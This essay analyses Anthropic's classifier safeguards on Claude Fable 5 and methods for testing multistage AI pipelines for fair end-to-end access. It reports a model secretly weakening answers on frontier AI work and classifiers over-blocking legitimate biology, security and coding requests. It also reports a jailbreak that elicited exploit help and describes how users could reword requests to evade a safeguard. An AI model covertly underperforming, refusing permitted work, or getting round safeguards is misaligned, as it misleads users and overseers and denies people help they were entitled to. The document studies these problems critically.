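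Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally strong safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk is. It also told Fortune that it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

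Neither reason explains the secrecy, which Anthropic defended by saying that people can probe a visible safeguard. For example, an engineer at a rival company who wants help with a training system could reword her request until the notice disappears. To withstand this, the classifier has to block many similar wordings, including innocent ones. If she gets a mediocre answer without a notice, she can't easily tell which wording worked, so the classifier can cover fewer wordings and catch fewer innocent people. She could still work it out by comparing Fable's answers with another model's, but that would take longer.

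An innocent researcher would have the same difficulty as the rival. If Fable gives her a slow training script, she may conclude that her own idea was bad, and she has no reason to reword the question, switch models or complain. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks so that it can narrow its safeguards, but a hidden safeguard would produce hardly any reports. Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to check the company's claim of "very few false positives".

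Understanding AI describes a related worry among academics who measure what models can do: a benchmark could include deliberately weakened answers without anybody knowing. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without his being told is "categorically misaligned". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes other critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen suspicions that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, pointed out that research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease now involves AI development too.

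On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, which would follow from its argument for secrecy.

The critics of hidden safeguards had the better argument. A hidden safeguard may make fewer mistakes, but nobody outside the company can confirm that, and users whose requests it never affects still have to wonder whether a weak answer was deliberate. Secrecy would be easiest to justify in areas like biology, where one successful attempt to get past a safeguard could kill many people, yet Anthropic had made its biology safeguard visible from the start.

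Making the safeguard visible did not satisfy everyone. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but thought it had not fully restored trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai in effect wanted the same, arguing that the lab with the best model should give up using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. This dispute is about who should hold power over AI, so telling users when the safeguard applies can't settle it.

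### Suspension and a stricter coding filter

On 12 June the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It said the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work inside or near the safety margin.

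Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, but the new classifier flagged more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This may happen again, because a company has much stronger reasons to make a classifier stricter than to loosen it. A bypass makes headlines and can provoke a government, while sending a programmer's debugging question to a weaker model only annoys the programmer.

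### From August to Fable 5.2

The August update, by contrast, cut biology fallbacks by 85%. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. It helped researchers in virology, toxicology or drug design much less, because Anthropic still intended to block a large part of their work.

The 85% is a fall in the number of fallbacks, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. That rate would also depend on whose requests count as legitimate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher's question about a virus triggered a fallback, it would not count as a false positive, because Anthropic intended to block it. The company could therefore truthfully report a very low false positive rate in biology even if the classifier blocked requests from most virologists.

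Fable 5.1 kept the biology safeguards and had a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model was better at hacking. Even so, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and the company began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, lab results, school biology | Mostly sent to Opus 4.8 | Far fewer fallbacks since August |
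| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Many still fall back, now to Opus 5 |
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Allowed since Fable 5.1 |
| Writing exploits or malware | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Still sent to Opus 4.8 |
| Developing frontier language models | Answered, but secretly weakened | Visible fallback since June |

The current version is Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that many questions on biology and cybersecurity still go to Opus models. A security engineer whose request the classifier flags in December gets the same Opus 4.8 she would have got in June, although Fable has improved twice since then. With each new release, users lose more when their requests are rerouted, unless the fallback model improves as well.

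Anthropic's score table for the new model gives some idea of how much the safeguards lower performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the classifiers made little difference there. The table lists scores for Mythos but not Fable in cybersecurity and protein design, the subjects where a Fable user would most want to know the classifiers' effect.

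Similar classifiers now also cover a more widely used model. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 now sends some biology requests to Opus 5. As ordinary models become more capable, their users will probably face checks that once applied only to the most powerful ones.

### What a fallback is like in practice

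When a request falls back to a weaker model in Anthropic's own apps, a message explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model. The user can switch back, but the flagged message stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again, so she often has to edit it first. If she turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until she decides what to do.

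People who use Claude through another organisation's app may not get a fallback when a classifier blocks their request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained to developers in June that fallback was off by default and that they had to request it in every call to the model. Features such as a retry button often build their own calls, so a developer could easily forget to request fallback in one of them. If that call were blocked, it would return no answer but still give status code 200, which normally means success, so a monitoring system that only counts error codes would miss the problem.

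A fallback could be hard to notice even when it worked. If the classifier blocked a streamed answer before the first word, the stream began with the weaker model's reply, and the app could detect the switch only by checking the usage record. Bricken and colleagues warn that logs based on the model a developer requested will be wrong in these cases. A hospital could build an assistant on Fable 5, never show its patients a notice, and credit Fable with answers that came from Opus. Anthropic's visible safeguard would then be hidden from the patients, who wouldn't know they had been excluded from Fable.

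Anthropic has also changed which blocked requests it charges for. In June it didn't charge for a request that a classifier stopped before any output. By September it charged for blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, but still not for those in cybersecurity. If a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far. The fallback model's answer costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of loading the conversation into that model.

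At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), a biologist whose request is blocked after she sends 100,000 tokens of research papers pays $1 for no answer, then pays Opus's rate for the reply. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests because free refusals help coordinated attackers, who can test thousands of wordings at no cost. It says it charges only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but doesn't give the rates. The reason is sensible, but an honest virologist whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose also pays. Refunding users who later prove that their work is legitimate would remove most of the unfairness.

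### Verified access and who is left out

People whose work the classifiers block can apply for looser safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program serves biology and medicine, and the Cyber Verification Program serves security teams. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company recently expanded both programs and that members can now apply to use Mythos 5.2.

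Verifying who is asking is a better solution than moving the classifier's threshold. A classifier given only a question about growing a virus can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from a terrorist, but a check on the person asking might reveal the difference. The classifier can then stay strict for unverified users without blocking the laboratory.

The check works best for people who belong to an institution. Anthropic invites applications to the life sciences programme from organisations that do legitimate research. An independent student, a retired virologist or a patient researching her rare disease may have nothing suitable to submit. A freelance security researcher could have the same trouble, though Anthropic has said that it vets individuals as well as organisations for Mythos 5.1. Even under identical rules, a small laboratory in a country that Anthropic's staff know little about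 might find it harder than a famous university to prove that its work is legitimate.

AI researchers seem to have no equivalent. The two programmes cover security and life sciences, so an academic who studies how companies train frontier models has nowhere obvious to apply.

Nationality can also affect access. During the June suspension, the US government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad. The episode was unusual, but it showed that a government can take away access from people a company has already verified.

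Confidentiality is another obstacle. To use Fable models, customers must normally let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks and partly to find false positives. Some clinics and companies can't allow that. Eligible customers can get an exemption for now, and Anthropic is building a version of its monitoring that leaves the data on customers' own systems.

### Other laboratories and unequal errors

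Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report also suggest this, since a security worker refused by Fable 5 could have got the same help from GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI appears to separate some hacking abilities from its general model, because Anthropic's November score table uses a version called GPT-6 Cyber for OpenAI's cybersecurity result. For notifying users, the closer comparison is OpenAI's age check, which doesn't mark the individual answers it changes, whereas Anthropic's apps now do.

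Strict filters at one company lose much of their protective value if a rival offers the same ability without them, but they still hinder honest users. They are most useful for abilities that no other public model has. Anthropic blocked biology requests so broadly for this reason, but said the reason did not apply to the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

Neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor its August update breaks its figures down by language, country or occupation. The figures may differ between these groups. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that some guards that check AI agents blocked more harmless steps when the request wasn't in English. If most of a biology classifier's training examples are in English, a nurse's question about a toxin might be more likely to fall back when asked in Hindi than when asked in English.

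Anthropic has also begun to adjust its Opus safeguards using "account trust signals", but its help page doesn't list them. These signals could spare long-standing customers many wrong blocks, but could also make new users, or people who share an account, look less trustworthy than they are. Anthropic already keeps 30 days of traffic partly to reduce false positives, so it could have experts judge a sample of flagged requests in several languages and publish the results.

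## How losses at several stages combine

When a nurse asks an assistant about a toxin by voice, the speech recognizer has to transcribe her question correctly, and the toxicity screen and misuse classifier both have to let it through, before the core model can help her. Each stage may work for most people like her, but she needs all of them to work on the same question. Small losses at several stages can therefore add up to a large one, which a test of the core model alone will not detect.

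### From pass rates to people served

For any group of users, the end-to-end success rate *E* is

*E* = *P* × *s* + *d* × *t*

Here *P* is the share of the group's legitimate attempts that reach the core model intact, calculated by multiplying the pass rates of all the gates. The model succeeds with a share *s* of these. The gates divert a share *d* of all attempts, for instance to a fallback model or a phone line, and a share *t* of those succeed there. A garbled request also counts as diverted because it didn't arrive intact, though the model may still infer what the person meant. A blocked request with no alternative route adds no successes.

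Suppose a service has three gates and diverts nobody. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at gate 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Pass rate at gate 2 | 98% | 92% |
| Pass rate at gate 3 | 99% | 96% |
| Share reaching the core model | 96.0% | 83.9% |
| Success among arrivals | 90% | 90% |
| End-to-end success rate | 86.4% | 75.5% |

A test of the model alone shows no gap, because the model succeeds with 90% of the inputs that reach it from either group. The whole system, however, serves 86.4% of A and 75.5% of B, a gap of almost 11 points. Testing each gate separately also understates the gap, because the two groups' pass rates differ by at most six points at any one gate.

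A better core model would slightly widen the gap. If it succeeded with 95% of the inputs that reach it, the system would serve 91.2% of A and 79.7% of B. Even with a perfect model, the system would serve only 83.9% of B, less than the share of A it already serves. Raising B's pass rate at the second gate to 98% would help B more than the 95% model would, bringing its end-to-end rate to 80.4%.

Other layered systems have the same limit. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes job recommenders in which one stage cuts millions of items to a few hundred or thousand before other models score them. Fairness audits mostly examine the scoring, but the first cut can be a bottleneck even if every later stage is fair. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that look up documents before writing an answer, because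 no later stage can recover a document that the search left out. The paper still corrects only the component that reorders the retrieved documents. An operator may therefore not have to fix every gate, but it has to pick one where much of the loss occurs.

Diverting stopped requests to a weaker model can recover part of the loss. If half of them were diverted and the weaker model succeeded with 60% of those, the service would help 87.6% of A and 80.3% of B. The gap would shrink from 10.9 points to 7.3 because B has more stopped requests to recover.

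The gap widens on longer tasks. If a task takes five messages, each message has to pass all three gates, and failures are independent, then all five get through for 82% of A's tasks but only 42% of B's.

### How a gate can flatter the model

Averages for a group can also hide large differences within it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people from one group send voice questions to a service that rejects noisy recordings. Of these people, 800 have good phones. The check passes 95% of their clips, and the model succeeds with 92% of those that pass. The other 200 have old phones, so the check passes only 40% of their clips, and the model succeeds with 60% of those that pass.

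| | Good phones (800) | Old phones (200) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the model | 760 | 80 | 840 |
| Served with the check | 699 | 48 | 747 |
| Served without the check | 736 | 120 | 856 |

With the check, the model scores 89% on arrivals (747 out of 840), while the system serves 74.7% of the group. Without the check, the same model's score falls to 85.6% and the share served rises to 85.6%. People with old phones make up a fifth of the group, but the check reduces them to less than a tenth of arrivals, so their difficulties barely affect the score. A team judged by the model's score would have a reason to keep the check, or even tighten it.

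Removing the check may be the wrong choice. The model would fail 144 people instead of 93, and a farmer may be better off recording her question again than following bad advice about a medicine. The example assumes that the rejected clips are no harder to answer than the accepted ones from the same phones. A check that works at all would mostly reject harder clips, so the gain from removing it would probably be smaller than the example suggests.

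Models that decline uncertain cases can be misleading in the same way. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five datasets that declining these cases could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model declined more cases. When the researchers first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group without declining any cases, declining the uncertain ones improved accuracy for each group. An operator should therefore narrow a recognizer's accuracy gaps between groups before it starts discarding uncertain transcripts.

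Policing researchers have struggled with this problem for years. Police records leave out people whom officers saw but did not investigate. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that if officers discriminate in choosing whom to investigate, estimates of discrimination based on those records are biased. Suppose officers stop white people only on strong suspicion but stop Black people on weak suspicion. The two groups in the records are then not comparable, and officers who treat both the same after the stop may still be treating Black people more harshly than they would treat white people under equal suspicion.

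Researchers can sometimes correct for this. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) use differences in how intensively officers enforce the law to estimate who was at risk of arrest. In Chicago and Seattle, Black people made up 56% of those arrested but, by this estimate, only about 49% of those at risk. A service that has run a gate at several thresholds could try something similar, since the extra people who get through at a looser threshold are the ones a stricter threshold removes.

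### When the same people fail at several gates

Multiplying pass rates gives the right answer only if each rate is conditional, meaning that it covers just the people who reached that gate. For two gates:

P(pass both) = P(pass gate 1) × P(pass gate 2 | passed gate 1)

The rates for groups A and B were conditional in this sense. Suppose instead that an operator had tested each gate separately on all of B's requests and found that the gates stopped 5%, 8% and 4% of them. The share that would get through all three gates would depend on how many of the same requests the gates stopped.

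| Who fails | Share passing all three gates |
|---|---|
| Different people at each gate | 83% |
| Unrelated failures | 83.9% |
| The same people, as far as possible | 92% |

Overlap reduces the number of people who lose out, but it concentrates the loss on them. In the last row, 8% of the group fail and the rest never do. Overlap can also hide the harm a gate does. Everyone who fails the first gate would also fail the second, so fixing only the first would help nobody.

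Some overlap between the people who fail at each gate is likely, because an accent or an old phone can cause trouble at more than one. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were unrelated. If 5% of people fail one gate and 8% fail another, 0.4% would be expected to fail both by chance. If 4% do, the ratio is 10.

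They tested whether shared components raise this ratio. Sharing training data reliably raised it on three datasets. Building classifiers on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developers adapted the model. Two gates trained on similar data may well reject the same people, but sharing a language model doesn't necessarily have that effect. Operators can't calculate the ratio from a live pipeline's logs, because a request that fails the first gate never reaches the second.

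### Retries

A person whose request fails can often try again or use another channel, and she succeeds if any one attempt passes every stage. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, analyse the same structure in college admissions, where a student needs both a place and enough financial aid from at least one college. They prove that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair, and that unfair components can be carefully combined into a fair system. Testing the components separately therefore can't show whether the system is fair.

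In one example, two groups have the same 75% success rate on a single try. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance on each try. In the second group, half always succeed and the other half have a 50% chance on each try. After two tries, 93.75% of the first group have succeeded and 87.5% of the second. Retries help most when failures are random, as when a lorry drives past during a recording. They don't help a blind person who is given a visual CAPTCHA.

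Dwork and Ilvento don't think this new gap is a serious objection to second chances. The second try brings everyone's chances closer together and makes nobody worse off. But a service that compares only first attempts would report that the two groups fare equally, even though some people in one group need far more tries.

Giving everyone the same number of tries doesn't guarantee equal results either. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) studies employers who estimate skill from noisy tests. If the tests are noisier for one group, giving both groups the same number of tests and applying the same rule won't produce the same outcomes. A voice service has this problem if its confidence scores are less reliable for some accents. It could ask any caller to repeat an uncertain request without knowing their accent, but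 the callers whose speech it recognizes least accurately would then spend the most time repeating themselves.

### Fair stages that make an unfair whole

An operator might hope that making every gate fair would make the whole pipeline fair. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when that hope is justified, using a company that first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They call a decision (1 + ε)-equal-opportunity fair if

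(1 + ε) × P(chosen | qualified, majority) ≤ P(chosen | qualified, minority)

With ε = 0, qualified people from the minority must succeed at least as often as qualified people from the majority. A larger ε gives those from the minority an advantage, which an employer might use to offset known bias.

Fairness carries through the two stages under three assumptions:

1. The interview stage is fair, by a factor of 1 + ε, to people who are qualified for the job.
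2. The hiring stage is fair, by a factor of 1 + δ, to qualified people who got an interview.
3. Nobody gets the job without an interview.

The whole process is then fair to within a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The proof multiplies probabilities, as the formula for pass rates does, because a qualified person's chance of getting the job is her chance of an interview times her chance of getting the job once interviewed.

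The first assumption is the difficult one, because a company may choose whom to interview from résumés alone, and somebody can be good at a job but bad at writing a résumé. Suppose each group has 100 people who could do the job. In the majority 90 of them have good résumés, and in the minority 60 do, perhaps because nobody showed the others how to write one. The company interviews everyone with a good résumé and nobody else, then hires 80% of the qualified interviewees from each group. It treats the groups equally by the standard used at each stage, but it hires 72 of the qualified people from the majority and only 48 from the minority.

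Many stages also apply their own standard. A misuse classifier whose rules deliberately block some legitimate work could apply those rules equally to everyone and still block far more legitimate requests from one group than from another.

Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, prove that a selection that is fair at every stage, among the people who reach that stage, is also fair at the end. Despite the apparent contradiction, this agrees with Bower and colleagues' result, because the proof uses a single definition of a good candidate throughout, as Bower and colleagues' first assumption requires. For a service, this means choosing one definition of a legitimate request and testing every gate against it.

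A fair final result can hide unfair stages that cancel out. In a toy example from Bower and colleagues, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Tripling the minority's chances at either stage raises the average number of jobs it gets from 0.2 to 0.5, but the other stage can undo the whole gain. Allowing stages to cancel out can also make selection more precise. In experiments by Emelianov and colleagues, selection was sometimes up to 1.6 times as precise when fairness was required only at the end as when it was required at every stage.

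Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, found a case of this in working software. They measured the effect of each data-processing stage in 37 machine learning pipelines by removing it and comparing the predictions. One pipeline, which predicted credit risk, favoured women by 0.5 percentage points. Without its two processing stages, it favoured men by 11.7 points. One of those stages changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women. Removing a stage because it favours one group could therefore make the final result less equal. But this stage reduced the gap partly by turning more people down, which would be a poor way to equalise access to an assistant.

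Gates also can't compensate for each other as much as hiring stages can. A company can triple a 10% chance of an interview, but no gate can pass more than 100% of requests. If an early gate stops 16% of a group's requests and offers no retry or other channel, later stages can serve at most 84% of them.

### What simple audits miss

These results compare groups, whereas Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study whether similar individuals have similar chances of each outcome. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, they consider pipelines that choose a team and then score its members, and show that the result can be arbitrarily unfair even when each of the two stages looks fair.

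The trouble comes from comparing people with their teammates. In one example, each team divides a bonus pool of 100, with more for its most qualified members. Alice and Eve are equally qualified and on the same team, so they get 35 each. Frank is just as qualified but gets 57 because he is on a weaker team. An auditor who checked each team separately would find nothing wrong.

A company could cause this with good intentions. Suppose it places talented people from a minority together so they can support one another, and spreads talented people from the majority across the other teams. It then promotes the best person on each team. The talented minority members compete with each other and win fewer promotions, although everyone had a fair chance of being on a team. Checking that the teams are equally good on average doesn't solve the problem either, because a malicious company could pass that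 check and still put each minority member beside a slightly more qualified colleague from the majority.

If the first stage is fair to individuals, that fairness carries through to the second stage as long as both use the same standard of who is similar to whom and the second ignores who else passed the first. An assistant mostly meets the last condition, since its answer to one user rarely depends on who else got through. But a rate limit on a shared network address depends on requests from other people using that address, and a language model's summary of a public consultation depends on which replies passed the screening.

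Dwork and colleagues also show that the choice of whom to count can hide a problem. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of getting a job. Once hired, one has an 80% chance of promotion and the other 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points if we count only people who got the job, but five points (8% versus 3%) if we count everyone who applied.

An operator needs both a model-only test, which counts only people whose requests reach the model, and an end-to-end test, which also counts those whose requests were stopped earlier. In the example of groups A and B, only the end-to-end test reveals the gap. But if a gate stops 90% of requests, as a very strict biology classifier might, a serious gap among the remaining 10% could look trivial in the end-to-end figures.

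### How requests differ from job applications

Most of this theory comes from hiring, where an applicant either passes a stage or doesn't. A gate can also pass on a damaged request, such as a garbled transcript. If the service logs that request as passed, multiplying the logged pass rates will overstate how many people's requests reach the model intact.

Employers also usually have a fixed number of places to fill, so helping one applicant displaces another. An assistant can normally answer one more request without refusing anybody else. Raising group B's pass rates therefore doesn't have to lower group A's, though it may require more computing or let more abuse through.

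This difference matters in the debate over whether many organisations should rely on one algorithm. Critics worry that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people are left without jobs whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, a person is more likely to find a job when firms use different algorithms, but they object that this assumes there are extra jobs.

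AI services usually have room for more users. Their filters mostly use thresholds, so admitting one person doesn't require rejecting another. Suppose three assistants each have a filter that blocks 5% of people. If the filters fail independently, about one person in 8,000 is blocked by all three. If all three assistants use the same filter, it is one in 20. Overlap between filters therefore reduces the number of people excluded when they must pass several filters in one pipeline, but increases it when they could have turned to another service.

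Hedden and Raghavan do point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when results depend on a single algorithm. If a company supplies the same bot filter to thousands of websites, one correction can help users of all of them.

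## How to test the whole system

An end-to-end test has to start where users start, at the public entrance, and follow each request through every gate.

### What ordinary evaluations leave out

Most evaluations use a program to send typed prompts to a model through a developer interface, so nobody signs in, solves a CAPTCHA or speaks into a phone.

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Native speakers checked the translations, and people reviewed the answers. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The design suited that comparison, but every Telugu prompt was clean Telugu text, so the results can't show whether a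 Telugu speaker's spoken question would have reached either model.

System cards often report tests run without the classifiers around a model, because a company needs to know how the model behaves if they fail. Anthropic ran its standard safety and bias tests for the Fable 5.1 generation on Mythos 5.1, so the low refusal rate it reports doesn't reflect the effect of the classifiers that the public faces. The same is true of the rate it reports for Fable 5. The Fable 5.1 card's summary compares those classifiers with the ones on two other Claude models, but doesn't compare their effects on different groups of users. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production".

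OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor and more consistent limits for users under 18. Both are overall results for the model. An adult whom ChatGPT's age classifier mistakes for a child will presumably also face those limits more consistently, so improving the model can increase the harm from a classifier's error.

Comparing Fable with Mythos is more useful, because only their safeguards differ. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. By paddo's account, the cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic could compare Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 the same way, using requests from different groups.

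### A test procedure

An operator with access to its own logs could test a pipeline as follows:

1. List every gate in the order a request meets it, including fixed settings such as time limits and maximum text lengths.
2. Recruit people from the groups the service is meant to reach, and give them matched requests.
3. Have them use the public entrance on their own devices, and count each attempt when it starts.
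4. Log what each gate received, what it decided and what it passed on.
5. Replay every stopped or garbled request directly to the core model.
6. Report each stage by group, with the number of requests behind each figure.

Matched requests express the same need and have the same correct answer, but each person should word them naturally. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation wasn't good enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt mix two languages, which could also confuse a language identifier.

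Testers should change one thing at a time where they can. If a woman with an unfamiliar accent calls from an old phone on a shared network address and her request doesn't get through, there are at least three possible causes. Repeating the request from a newer phone, and then over another network, would help separate them.

People have to send the test requests because bot filters treat programs differently. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser set-ups. The block rate was 15% for a version of the Chromium browser with no visible window and 7% for the others. An operator that tests with a script therefore measures how its filter treats scripts. If the operator exempts the script, the test skips the filter.

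It's also easy to leave blocked attempts out of the results. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 research papers that relied on automated visits to websites, and 83% didn't discuss blocking. Only 5% gave a blocking rate. An operator makes the same mistake if it counts only the questions it receives. Testers should record each attempt before they open the app, so that attempts that end at the sign-in page still count.

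Each request needs a reference number that stays with it through every gate. For each gate, the log should record the version, score, action, and the text or audio passed on, because a garbled transcript would otherwise look like a success. Testers can agree to this storage in advance, but storing everything ordinary users say would be much harder to justify.

Test results should also include the date of the test. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outsider's small project, sent harmless academic questions to Fable 5 and used Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a measured error rate may soon be outdated. An operator should repeat at least part of its test whenever a classifier changes.

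Replaying a request shows whether a gate's error kept the person from getting a good answer. Testers give the core model the original request, or a careful human transcript if it was spoken. If the model answers well, the gate caused the failure; otherwise, fixing the gate alone wouldn't have helped. Testers can also send a stopped request to the next gate to see whether several gates reject the same requests.

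In an invented example, a city council tests its voice assistant with 400 legitimate requests from each of two groups. Anyone whose request is stopped or garbled gets no useful answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 |
| Stopped by the bot filter | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected as too noisy | 8 | 36 |
| Garbled by the speech recognizer | 12 | 44 |
| Stopped by the misuse classifier | 4 | 4 |
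| Reached the core model intact | 372 | 296 |
| Answered well | 335 | 266 |
| Lost at a gate, but answered well on replay | 25 | 81 |

The end-to-end success rate is 84% for A and 67% for B, a gap of about 17 points. If every replayed request had originally reached the model, the rates would have been 90% and 87%. The gates therefore account for about 14 of the 17 points, and the other three could easily be due to chance. The misuse classifier treated both groups alike, so a council that tested only that gate would have found nothing wrong.

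EVA-Bench, the voice-agent benchmark, also counts completed tasks, but it uses simulated callers. This makes the test cheaper to repeat, so an operator could use simulated callers for frequent checks and recruit people for the full test.

### An audit of a video classifier

Subasi and Chudziak's audit of MTikGuard shows why testers should look at several stages. MTikGuard is a published research system for flagging TikTok videos unsuitable for children. TikTok doesn't run it, and the researchers had to rebuild it because its developers hadn't released their processed data.

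MTikGuard samples frames from a video, transcribes the speech and extracts any text on the screen. It joins the speech and screen text and cuts the result at a fixed length. It then encodes the remaining text and the frames separately, and a final layer combines them and chooses a label. Subasi and Chudziak ran 790 test clips through it: 482 in Vietnamese, 234 in English and 74 whose language the software couldn't confidently detect. They compared the language groups at the input, in the encoded features and in the final decisions.

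Only 200 of the 790 clips were safe, which left few on which to compare false positive rates.

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6–16% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3–20% |
| Not detected | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5–45% |

The largest gap in the rate of wrongly flagged clips was 7.97 percentage points, between English clips and those with no detected language. That comparison used 58 clips. If one of the two wrongly flagged clips with no detected language had passed, that group's rate would have been 8.3%, lower than the English rate.

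The researchers applied Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, and got a *p*-value of 0.59. If the classifier's true error rates were the same for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 59% of the time. The result is no evidence of unequal treatment, but it is weak evidence of equal treatment because the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a real gap of the observed size. For that chance, called the test's power, to reach 80% with so few clips, the true false positive rate for undetected languages would have had to be about 45% to 50%.

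The researchers could use every clip at the input stage. The text limit was 64 word pieces, the short chunks the software splits text into. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, and the median English clip kept 76.2%. The difference was statistically significant, though only narrowly after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042).

Subasi and Chudziak attribute it to how the software splits words into pieces. Vietnamese needed 6.9% more pieces per character, and the amount of text per clip didn't differ significantly between the languages. But 6.9% more pieces would lower 76.2% only to about 71%. The Vietnamese clips may well have contained more text too, even though the difference was too uncertain to be significant.

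The text limit could have a much larger effect in other languages. Subasi and Chudziak cite research in which the same content took up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The limit could also matter when a classifier screens messages to an assistant. If someone describes an insult in detail and then asks how to report it, a classifier with a short limit might process the insult but not the question.

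A simple classifier could identify a clip's language group from the encoded text features far better than chance, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.30 for shuffled labels. It did no better than chance with the encoded video features. We would expect software to encode Vietnamese and English text differently, and the text result doesn't show that the final layer uses the difference unfairly.

The researchers also measured the gap after removing parts of the input. Removing the speech or the screen text didn't change it. The gap fell to zero without the video, but only because MTikGuard then flagged every clip, safe or not, so a gap of zero can mean that a classifier has stopped working.

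The audit didn't show that the text limit changed any decision, and Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit. The frames may have made up for the missing text, or the harm may have been too small to detect with so few safe clips. Raising the limit would be an easy first experiment, since it is a single number in the code.

### How many requests a test needs

An operator can work out in advance how many requests would be enough. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates it expects in two groups. A standard approximation for the number of legitimate requests needed from each group is

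*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With the audit's rates of 8.7% and 16.67%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0794 + 0.1389) / 0.0797² ≈ 270

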